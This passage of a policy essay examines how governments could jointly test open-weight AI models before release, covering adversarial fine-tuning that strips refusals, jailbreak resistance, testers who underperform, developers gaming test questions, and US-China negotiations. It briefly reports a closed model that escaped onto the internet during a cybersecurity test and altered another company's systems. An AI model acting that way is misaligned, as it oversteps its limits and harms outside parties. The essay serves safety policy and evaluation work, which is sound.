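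As a middle option, the developer could let people fine-tune the model without giving them the weights. Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in the idea. Users can train the model on their own data, while the company can still monitor them and withdraw access. This allows more misuse than ordinary access, but less than publishing the weights.

Each stage is supposed to help people prepare for the next. Defenders could use the model to find and fix software flaws before attackers get it, and vetted researchers could study how it works internally. In the invented example, these preparations might raise the danger level from 60 to 65 by making society harder to attack. A marginal rule alone does not bring them about.

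The company does not promise that every model will reach the final stage. But it has not yet decided what evidence should move a model to the next stage, what should halt the process or how to measure whether society is ready. It says it will publish a more detailed framework. Without one, a developer under commercial pressure could call almost any short delay a staged release. Inkling is a weak precedent, because Thinking Machines offered the model's weights for download on launch day.

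### Do other developers report such tests?

Few dispute in principle that assessing the worst case for an open-weight model requires studying the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* takes this position, but adds that nobody yet knows how to do this rigorously. Inkling is the clearest example from 2026 of a developer other than OpenAI reporting such a study.

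Z.AI came close with GLM-5.3. Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the company introduced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI, describe this as a staged release in which vetted security partners tested the model first. Z.AI published the weights on 28 August, after what it called two weeks of additional safety evaluation. The announcement, as reported in IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), does not mention fine-tuning. Three months later, Z.AI put its name to the framework that calls adversarial fine-tuning tests necessary.

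By Z.AI's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, up from 24.4 for its predecessor, GLM-5.2. A rule that allowed only small increases in capability over public models would probably have stopped this release, or at least required a close look. But the size of the increase depends on which public model is used for comparison. TechInformed reports that Moonshot had also published the weights of Kimi K3 by then, after British and American government institutes had tested it. If Kimi K3 was already better than GLM-5.2 at this task, GLM-5.3 raised the best score among public models by less than 30 points.

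Other releases have been much smaller advances. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, to be only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. A marginal rule might well have allowed its release.

Government testers don't always cover what developers leave out. CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2's safeguards using jailbreak prompts, and noted that people who run the model themselves can bypass the safeguards even if those safeguards resist such prompts well.

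### How fast the baseline is rising

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that open models are 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in hacking. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on them as the best closed models from February. The higher figure comes from cyber ranges. On one, a simulated company network where a complete attack takes 32 steps, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it used only a few ranges. It also made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

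Price also matters, because an attacker can afford to run a cheaper model far more often. On tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. A marginal rule based only on scores would treat a new model as adding nothing if it matched an existing one at a fraction of the price.

Meanwhile, closed models have become much more dangerous. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached Critical, the level above High in its framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that it had. Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach that level. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only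 a general goal.

Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious, more recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. While solving these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

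OpenAI decided that it could release Astra safely because it limited access to the most advanced hacking skills, monitored use and trained the model to refuse harmful requests. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of jailbreak attempts. Users could get around all of these safeguards if Astra were an open-weight model.

If open models stay 4 to 7 months behind, one could match Astra's September 2026 capabilities between January and April 2027. This is an extrapolation, and AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made from April 2026. The ExploitBench scores suggest that open models were still far behind in August, though Z.AI and OpenAI ran the test separately and may have used different setups.

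Open models may already have reached OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it judged every model it had evaluated to be well short of that level. In February 2026, it deployed the first model it treated as High, and GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from that month on AISI's short tasks. This doesn't prove that GLM-5.2 would count as High, since OpenAI uses other tests and judges the evidence as a whole. But if it does count as High, a ceiling set at that level would already need the exception for models that only match what is public.

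The comparison also depends on whether the public models are open or closed. Tse and colleagues would decide how much testing an open model needs by comparing it with the best closed models, and would require only light measures for a model well below them. Their red lines would still apply to such a model. But since Astra, a model could be far behind the best closed models and still be more dangerous than any open model attackers can already download.

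## What a common release test would have to specify

OpenAI could test gpt-oss without a detailed rule because it chose the attacker, the training data and the evaluations itself, and its Safety Advisory Group decided what the results meant. If two governments want the same model to pass or fail in both countries, their test must specify all of this precisely enough that testers working separately reach the same verdict.

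### What the EU and the United States already ask for

In Europe, the closest thing to such a rule is the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says the chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. These companies must use state-of-the-art methods to bring out what a model can do, with at least as much skill as the people likely to misuse it. The chapter lists fine-tuning as a suitable method. Developers who rely on safeguards must also test them under attack, and the chapter again gives fine-tuning as an example.

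An attacker would fine-tune an open-weight model, so a developer testing one seriously would have to fine-tune it too. But the Code lists fine-tuning only as an example, alongside better prompts and tools, so a developer could argue that the other methods were enough.

In January 2025, the U.S. AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, published a second version of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* for public comment. The guidelines are voluntary and still in draft. They advise developers to use fine-tuning and other methods to get the highest scores they can on dangerous tasks. If an attacker could put in more effort than the testers did, developers should account for the difference when they interpret the results. The institute also recommends proxy tasks that are no harder than the real ones, because a model that fails an easier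 task would probably fail the real one too.

| Choice | OpenAI's gpt-oss test | EU Code | NIST draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Skilled, with a seven-figure computing budget | Whoever is likely to misuse the model | Set by the developer for each threat |
| Fine-tuning | For biology and hacking | An example of a suitable method | One way to raise scores |
| Threshold | High, with unpublished test scores | Measurable levels that the developer defines | The developer's own risk tolerance |
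| Comparison with other models | In biology | Can reduce the testing a model needs | Central, since the draft covers only added risk |
| Outside testers | Reviewed the method and ran some biology tests | Required, with exceptions | Recommended |
| If the risk is too high | No release until OpenAI has reduced it | Withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall | Change or delay the release |

Neither official text specifies a budget, a set of tests or a passing score. Since each signatory of the Code defines its own levels of risk, two companies could test identical models, follow the Code and make opposite decisions about release.

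### Which models the rule covers

People publish thousands of open-weight models, and most of them can do little harm, so a test costing millions of dollars can't apply to all of them. Size is the easiest cut-off to check. The NIST draft covers models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are good at dangerous tasks, or that someone could easily modify to be good at them. But parameter count is a poor guide to danger, because developers keep making small models more capable.

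A cheap screening test would work better. The tester removes the model's refusals, which may cost only tens of dollars, and runs the proxy evaluations. Only a model that scores within, say, 20 points of the threshold goes on to the full test. After OpenAI removed gpt-oss's refusals, further training raised the four biology scores by at most 9 points, so a 20-point band would leave some room for better training methods.

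The rule also has to specify whose models it covers. If it applied only to original developers, it would not cover METR's biology start-up, which would publish new weights that nobody had tested. Extending it to everyone who fine-tunes a model would include thousands of hobbyists. The screening test could distinguish the start-up's model from hobbyists' models, because a hobbyist's version will usually score about the same as the original.

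### The attacker's budget, data and tools

The NIST draft has a useful list of attackers for biology and chemistry, including an organised violent group with some money, a single person with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor with little money or training. Governments could choose one of these and work out what that attacker could spend on fine-tuning. They would also have to decide whether to count a group that hires a machine-learning expert.

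Money is an unstable unit because computing gets cheaper. Hours on a named processor would be more stable, but better training methods also achieve more in each hour, so any figure needs a date and regular review. Skill is even harder to specify. Samwald and colleagues give indicative qualifications for model evaluators, such as a doctorate or three years of work in the field. Requiring these would exclude amateurs, but it would not bring most laboratories up to the level of OpenAI's own training team.

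Two testers with equal budgets may also train on different data. OpenAI used datasets that nobody else has, so no outside laboratory could have repeated its biology training exactly. Governments could assemble a common package of training data and tools, including a browser and a command line, and require every tester to use it. The package would be a minimum: testers could also try anything else within the budget, and the highest score from any attempt would count.

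### Turning scores into a verdict

Samwald and colleagues name four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over a model. Adversarial fine-tuning is best suited to testing for the weapons and hacking risks, where the danger comes mainly from people who would alter the model to do harm.

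A rule that uses several tests also has to specify how to combine their results. Suppose beating the human experts counts as failing. Fine-tuned gpt-oss far outscored the experts on Gryphon Free Response but stayed below their main baselines on OpenAI's other three biology tests, so it fails if beating them on any one test is enough and passes easily if a model has to beat them on all four to fail. OpenAI avoided this problem by judging the evidence as a whole, but because its thresholds were unpublished, as METR complained, outsiders can't tell what results would have counted as failing.

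The test would also have to account for chance. If the threshold is 60 and a model scores 57 on a test with 108 questions, the margin of error is about 9 points in either direction. A cautious rule would compare the top of that range, about 66, with the threshold, so this model would fail. Such a rule would give developers a reason to pay for longer tests, because a wide margin of error would count against them.

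A fixed ceiling with an exception for models that only match public ones still looks better than a purely marginal rule. The Code uses a different kind of comparison, under which a developer can do less testing if its model scores no higher than a "safe reference model" on simple benchmarks and nothing else suggests greater risk. The reference model must have gone through a full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025.

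Comparing a new model with a reference model whose own risks must be acceptable is safer than comparing it with the most dangerous model available. But this approach suits open-weight models poorly. If the reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another or complete the full assessment, and by then people could have downloaded the new model millions of times.

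### Two honest laboratories

Suppose two governments agree to block any open-weight model that an attacker with a seven-figure budget could fine-tune to score 60 on a common test. Each has its own laboratory test the same model. One laboratory spends $1 million, gets the model to 57 and passes it, while the other spends $9 million, gets it to 63 and fails it. Both results are honest and correct under the agreement, because both budgets have seven figures.

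The invented scores follow this formula, where b is the budget in millions of dollars:

s(b) = 57 + 6 × log₁₀(b)

Each tenfold increase in spending adds 6 points. The score reaches 60 at about $3.2 million, so the verdict depends entirely on whether the tester spends more or less than that.

The governments could settle the matter temporarily by writing $1 million into the rule. If the cost of the same training halves every year, in 20 months $1 million will buy what $3.2 million buys today, and the model that passed will fail the same test.

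A better solution is to report the score at several budgets. At $10,000, $100,000, $1 million and $10 million, this model would score 45, 51, 57 and 63. A government worried about lone amateurs and one worried about rich criminal groups could both use the same results, and anyone could estimate how soon falling prices might let attackers reach a higher score on the same budget. The three smaller runs together would add only 11 percent to the cost of the largest. Real scores will not rise this evenly, which is another reason to test at several budgets.

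Laboratories with similar resources can get different results from the same model. In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B together, and described the results in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. They used well-known public tests unrelated to weapons. On a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore first got 89.9 percent and the United States 96.4, although both had put the same worked examples in the prompt. The teams compared their code and the model's answers, and found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final number differently. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

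On a reading test, Britain got 73.3, Singapore 77.5 and the United States 82.7. No team had made an error on this test, but the American team had spent more time improving its instructions and had let the model reason before it answered. A difference of 9 points would reverse the verdict in the invented example, and fine-tuning a model involves many more choices than writing a prompt. The institutes discussed registering their methods in advance and agreeing on how to report negative results. A release test would need both, as well as shared code.

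### After a model fails

A developer whose model fails could keep it on its own servers, where monitoring and filters still work, or try to remove the dangerous ability and apply again. Moonshot voluntarily did something like the second option with Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The company removed hacking-related material from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks. On Moonshot's own hacking test, the model scored 81.0 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without these measures, but it still did better than its predecessor.

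Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A common rule would have to define that frontier. If the frontier includes closed models, Moonshot could release an open model far more dangerous than any other open model and still keep its word. As AsiaOne reports it, the announcement includes no test of whether an attacker could train the missing skill back in. An adversarial fine-tuning test would check this by training the filtered model on hacking exercises and measuring how much of the 9.5-point difference remained.

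A release test also needs a rule for repeated attempts. If a test catches 80 percent of dangerous models, a dangerous model has a 20 percent chance of passing on one attempt. If the developer can make trivial changes and take the test three times, the chance of passing at least once rises to 49 percent (1 − 0.8³), assuming the attempts are independent. The rule should therefore count the most dangerous result across all versions of a model that don't differ materially, and require developers to report every attempt.

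Governments would also need to retest published models, perhaps once a year, partly to warn hospitals, software companies and others what to defend against if the results are bad.

### Who runs the test

Self-testing is the quickest arrangement, keeps the weights inside the company, and leaves the work to the people who know the model best. But the developer loses money if the model fails, and under a binding rule it would have much more reason to stop testing too early than OpenAI had when it tested voluntarily. An outside review like METR's can correct a weak method, but it probably won't reveal that the developer carried out a good method badly.

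The Code goes further and requires outside evaluators to test the model themselves. A signatory can skip this if its model counts as similarly safe to a reference model, or if it can't find qualified evaluators, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty. This may be tolerable for a closed model, since the developer can correct a mistake later. But it is a serious loophole for open weights, and a common rule should make the developer wait until it finds qualified evaluators.

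A national institute has no financial stake in the result and can use secret information about real attackers, but another government may still suspect it of favoring its own country's companies. Joint testing removes some of that suspicion because each side sees what the other does, but it takes longest and both sides need access to the model. Under mutual recognition, each government accepts the other's verdict without repeating the test. This would be cheapest for a developer that wants to publish worldwide, but it has to come last because, as the example of the two laboratories shows, governments would first need to test some of the same models and get similar results.

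Governments have started testing AI models jointly. In the *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Commission tested AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on hacking. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Neither the United States nor China is on the list of participants.

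Seah and colleagues write that the institutes mainly wanted to find out where their methods differed, rather than how the models performed. In the tests on fraud and leaks, they gave one closed and one open-weight model the same tasks in nine languages, and compared the verdicts of two other models with those of human judges. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) later ran a smaller exercise on data leaks, with 12 routine office and web tasks, and agreed on the main features of the agent beforehand. Such work builds the habits that institutes would need for a common test. But these exercises tested how existing models behave, and agreeing on how to make a model as dangerous as possible would be much more delicate.

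### Checking a result after release

Once the weights are public, any government with enough computing power can repeat the test without the developer's permission or the other government's help. This is unusual in agreements about dangerous technology, where inspectors normally have to ask for access.

The government should first confirm that the developer published the model it tested. It can do this with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file that changes completely if even one number in the file changes. The developer would register the hash of the weights before the test, and anyone could compare it with the hash of the weights they downloaded. OpenAI's test would have failed this check because Wallace and colleagues used a near-final checkpoint. Under a common rule, developers would have to test the final weights, or at least repeat the most important parts of the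 test on them.

If the second government gets a much higher score, it has exposed a false pass, but it still doesn't know whether the first tester cheated, made a mistake or lacked a method invented later. To find out, it would need records from the original test. Signatories of the Code already have to give the EU's AI Office at least five random examples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the office asks. A release test would also need the training logs and a list of every attempt, which the developer could deposit under seal on the day of the test.

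A developer that expects others to repeat its test has a good reason to be honest, especially if it wants permission to publish its next model. But the weights it has already released remain public, so finding out later that a model should have failed the test helps less the more dangerous the model is.

A false fail is harder to expose than a false pass because outsiders cannot download and test a model that the developer has withheld. A government that blocked a harmless model, by mistake or to protect a competitor, might never have to explain its decision. Developers should therefore be able to ask for a second test by another country's institute.

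### Checking before release, and the case of Kimi K3

To prevent a mistaken release, the second government has to test the model before anyone can download it. It therefore needs access to unreleased weights, which are valuable to competitors and attackers. The developer could send a copy to a secure government site, let inspectors work on its own premises, or let them train and query the model remotely without seeing the weights. Remote access is safest for the developer, but it limits inspectors to what the developer's system allows.

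British and American testers ran into such limits in July 2026. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the two governments' institutes published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They ran only some of their hacking tests because of how they had to host the model, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on one benchmark, ExploitBench.

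Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent. The most serious outcome on this test is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. Kimi K3 never achieved it in 41 tasks, while the leading American models achieved it in 20 on average. In AISI's 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the American models reached step 28.5, but Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

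UK AISI and CAISI describe no fine-tuning, so their evaluation of Kimi K3 was not an adversarial fine-tuning test. They had switched off the outer safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so removing its refusals would probably have changed little. Training it on hacking might have helped more, but OpenAI's efforts with gpt-oss added no more than four points. Kimi K3 was 44 points behind the best closed models, so it would probably still have trailed them.

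The comparison with other open models was more relevant to a decision about open weights. Before anyone had tried to make Kimi K3 more dangerous, it already scored about 8 points higher than GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model at hacking. The institutes had not set a threshold for what was acceptable, so people could use their assessment to learn about Kimi K3 but not to pass or fail it.

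Moonshot also left only 11 days between the launch and the planned release of the weights, while the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. A common rule would have to set a minimum testing period, which should probably be longer for fine-tuning than for tests that leave the model unchanged.

Even so, the case is encouraging because two governments tested a Chinese company's model with the same methods and published one set of results before the planned release date. Adding a modest fine-tuning run to such an assessment would be easier than starting from scratch.

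### Securing the altered model

A thorough test produces a copy of the model that doesn't refuse requests and has had extra training in weapons science or hacking. Anyone who stole that copy could use it without doing the fine-tuning themselves.

The Code lists good protections for unreleased weights, including a register of every copy, strong encryption and background checks on staff. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests requiring two people to approve access. But under the Code, the security duties for a model end when its weights become public, and a model less capable than a public one is exempt from the start. It is unclear how these rules apply to an altered copy, which may be more dangerous than the original and remain on a company's servers long after the original's release. A common rule should treat the altered copy as a separate model with its own duties.

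Deleting such a copy is safest, but then inspectors can't examine it. The tester could keep it until the other government has accepted the result, then delete it. Joint testing at one site would also help, since both governments could share a single copy.

### Secret questions and published ones

A government's test questions about biological weapons reveal which steps it considers difficult and which agents it worries about. Sharing the questions with a rival could help the rival's weapons programme or show the rival where the government knows little.

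The two governments could share harmless proxy tests. Asking a model to troubleshoot an ordinary laboratory procedure reveals almost nothing sensitive, and that kind of test provided the best evidence about gpt-oss. Each government could run its sensitive questions privately and report only whether the model passed. The other would have to trust that report, so it would be unwise to let a secret test alone decide the verdict, but it could trigger a joint investigation.

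Publishing the questions makes results easier to check, but future models may learn the answers from the internet. With most benchmarks, developers have an incentive to let this happen because it raises their scores. In a release test, a higher score makes the model look more dangerous, so a developer who knew the questions might instead train the model to get those specific questions wrong. New questions on the same subject would expose this, and further training might restore the correct answers.

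Accidentally learning the test questions would still cause false fails. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advises developers to keep test questions out of the training data and to measure any overlap. The same advice applies to fine-tuning data. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on the public WMDP questions, so it could not have used them to measure the result. Governments could publish old questions each year and replace them with new ones, as many examination boards do. TroubleshootingBench, with its 52 unpublished procedures, suggests this is possible but slow.

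### Testers who try too little

Testers can easily pass a model by not trying very hard, even unintentionally. AISI could reasonably skip special effort when it compared open and closed models to study trends, but a release decision would require it.

Reading the documentation helps a little. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the methods that eight developers reported with what the Code requires. But a developer can apply every recommended method half-heartedly and still list them all in its report.

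Governments could instead examine the testers, using models whose hidden abilities the governments already know. For example, a government could take a model like the one in Che and colleagues' experiments, whose biology score unlearning had cut from 70 percent to 26 percent, and give it to a laboratory without revealing the original score. A laboratory that raised the score only to 28 percent, as the best prompt attack did, would not be ready to certify anything. One that reached 66 percent, as the best tampering attack did, probably would be. This exercise checks whether testers can recover suppressed knowledge. Teaching a model something new is harder and would need a separate exercise.

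The test would also have to specify how testers are paid. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends choosing attackers whose interests don't conflict with their task and rewarding them for success. A laboratory that receives the same fee whatever it finds has little reason to keep trying after a disappointing first week. A bonus for bringing a model over the threshold would encourage it to continue, but a second laboratory would have to confirm the score so that testers couldn't gain by exaggerating.

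### Who pays

A seven-figure test would be a small expense for OpenAI, but it could stop a university or start-up from publishing a model. Exempting small organisations would be a mistake, because the danger depends on the model, not its developer's size. The screening test would spare most small developers this expense, since their models are nowhere near the threshold.

Some smaller companies will still need the full test. Under the Code, they can ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations, and their reports can be less detailed. A shared public laboratory could do more by testing their models for free or at a reduced price. Governments could fund it through fees from the largest developers, who would also benefit from a certificate that other countries accept. The laboratory would have to limit how many models it tested each year, and the wait could itself become a burden, since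 a model may be out of date within months.

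## Whether governments would accept such a test

American companies make the best closed models, but most of the capable open-weight ones are Chinese, as Hedlin notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026). Both governments would therefore need to adopt a common test, since a test adopted by only one would miss the other country's models, such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 from China or gpt-oss and Inkling from the United States. Neither government is close to adopting one. In August 2026, the White House reportedly left open models out of its testing programme, and China's government promotes open release.

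### The American framework

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which is behind the American programme. It directs several agencies to build classified benchmarks for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they offer it to other trusted partners.

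The order doesn't mention open-weight models, fine-tuning or biology. It also says that nothing in the relevant part authorises a mandatory licence to develop, publish, release or distribute AI models. A compulsory release test would need another legal basis, most likely an act of Congress.

On 4 August, White House officials went through the resulting framework with AI companies but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. It also states that nothing in it should restrict open models after their release. Companies would submit a near-final version of a covered model, and the government would keep it in a high-security environment and log who used it.

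A test for open-weight models would need most of these arrangements too. Thirty days is also nearly three times the gap Moonshot planned between launching Kimi K3 and publishing its weights. But officials would have to add fine-tuning and cover biology, where OpenAI's test of gpt-oss gave its clearest evidence.

Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, describes the exemption as covering open models made by American companies. The framework was never likely to reach Chinese models either, because it relies on companies that want to stay on good terms with the US government. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) lists other tools officials have considered for Chinese models, including making American companies that host the models liable for security breaches and putting developers on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist.

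### Why the White House left open models out

The White House has not published its reasons for planning to exempt open models, so outsiders have to infer them. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the administration wanted to limit security risks without regulating so heavily that the United States lost the technology race to China. It adds that open models did not yet match the best American ones. If testers are scarce, starting with the most capable models makes some sense.

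*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association. Nvidia is a leading American developer of open-weight models, and its staff took part in the White House meetings, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition.

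MacCarthy thinks the campaign was right to oppose a ban on open models but wrong to seek an exemption from testing. He gives the example of Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1, which got out onto the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. He argues that it would be odd to exempt a model from the tests its closed predecessor needed because its weights will be published. His argument is good and, if anything, too mild, since Meta can correct a closed model after release but not an open one.

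Officials seem to have had doubts about the exemption from the start. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials told companies at the 4 August meeting that they were considering whether to include open models. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reported that open models might face review after a breakthrough in capability. By 13 August the change appeared to be under way. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cites a WIRED report that the framework would include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities.

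It is unclear whether that happened. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished in September. On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the choice of models among the things outsiders did not know. The reported trigger also has a flaw. If "frontier-level" means close to the best closed models, the threshold will rise as those models improve, and an open model could become dangerous without ever reaching it.

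### Is the framework really voluntary?

Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, in which he argues that companies can't safely refuse to take part. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It got approval for a broad launch in July.

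If Conner is right, American officials can already delay a release without a new law. But that power is a poor basis for a common test, because nobody outside the government knows what a model has to do to pass. Another country could not apply the same standard or check whether American officials had applied it fairly. Conner wants Congress to give the executive a temporary power to restrict models, including open ones, subject to public disclosure and court review.

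The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, the strictest recent American rule on exporting model weights, restricted exports of the weights of powerful closed models but exempted open-weight models (Jenner & Block, *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*). Extending controls to the publication of weights would be a considerable change in policy.

### The House report on Chinese models

Pressure for a tougher policy is growing in Congress, though mostly for reasons other than misuse. In November 2026, after a seven-month investigation, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. The committees compare this to the spread of Huawei network equipment, which Congress later paid billions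 of dollars to remove.

In their report, the committees cite an American developer, which reported in September that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, could build complete exploits by itself about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview had been considered too dangerous for general release. The committees add that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars in computing.

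A gap of five months is hardly different from six, and it falls within the British AI Security Institute's July estimate of four to seven, so it does little to support their conclusion that nobody can assume any longer that Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. More troubling, the delay protected people only for those months. If Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release widely in April, a comparable model with public weights should have been a serious matter in September, yet nobody had a rule for deciding whether Z.AI could publish it.

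Zhipu was already on the Entity List and published its model anyway, so blacklisting a company evidently does not stop it from releasing weights.

The committees' recommendations include building an American alternative, punishing companies that copy American models by training on their outputs, and setting lasting rules with allies. Those rules could include a common test, but China is not an ally. A Chinese official who read the report would see that the committees had commercial and intelligence reasons, as well as safety reasons, for wanting to reduce the use of Chinese models, and might well suspect that an American release test served all three purposes.

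### Open release as Chinese policy

The House committees report that China's cabinet, the State Council, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They describe a strategy in which Chinese companies, with state investment and subsidised computing, give models away to make foreign users dependent and then start charging. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

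This is a rival's account, and ordinary commercial motives would explain much of the behaviour. A company that trails the leaders can win users by giving its model away, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling without any help from the Chinese government. Either way, China would lose influence as well as sales if a test blocked its best open models.

China's government may not support unlimited openness, though. The House committees write that it has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models.

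If such a restriction covered published weights, officials would have to decide which models companies could release, and they could ask for test results first. But they might just as well use the restriction to keep valuable technology in the country, and a company that expected the restriction might publish its weights before it took effect.

Chinese leaders have also called for cooperation on safety. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at a November summit in Shenzhen, President Xi urged the two countries to address AI security risks together and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI. Xi's position commits China to little as long as it stays general. It is much harder to predict whether Beijing would hold back a leading Chinese model that failed the test, although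 Moonshot and Z.AI have both taken some precautions on their own.

### What the two governments have agreed so far

The United States and China have both endorsed a statement backing open-source AI with "strong security assurance". Ministers from the 21 economies of APEC, an Asia-Pacific trade forum, agreed to it in Chengdu on 23 July 2026. According to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026), the statement also calls for respect for security, data protection and intellectual property. China's industry minister, Li Lecheng, who chaired the meeting, described the statement as APEC's first on AI to secure ministerial cooperation on open source.

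The reported wording includes no release test, and "strong security assurance" could mean almost anything from scanning the model files for malware to adversarial fine-tuning. Wei Sun, an analyst at the research firm Counterpoint, thinks the phrase helps governments that are hesitant about open models but want to test and use them. It may be most useful here because a government that proposed a release test could present it as a way to carry out something both sides had already endorsed.

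Talks between the United States and China have come closer to the subject. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States was open to discussing shared risks, according to Curi and Caputo's *Scoop* (2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

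According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that he expects the US and China to exchange good practice for evaluating advanced models before release. This appears to be the nearest either government has come publicly to the idea of a common test. But exchanging methods would not commit either government to using them, and Bessent did not single out open-weight models.

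A week later, the two governments had not explained who would staff even the simpler incident channel or what would follow an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out. If they find it hard to define an incident serious enough for an alert, they will find it much harder to set a score that blocks a company's product.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety at the Shenzhen summit on 19 November. The clearest commitment concerned military decisions that use AI, in which the leaders agreed humans should always take part, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government has announced an agreement on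 release tests. The two countries were also still competing, and the United States had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting.

### Europe and the countries that use free models

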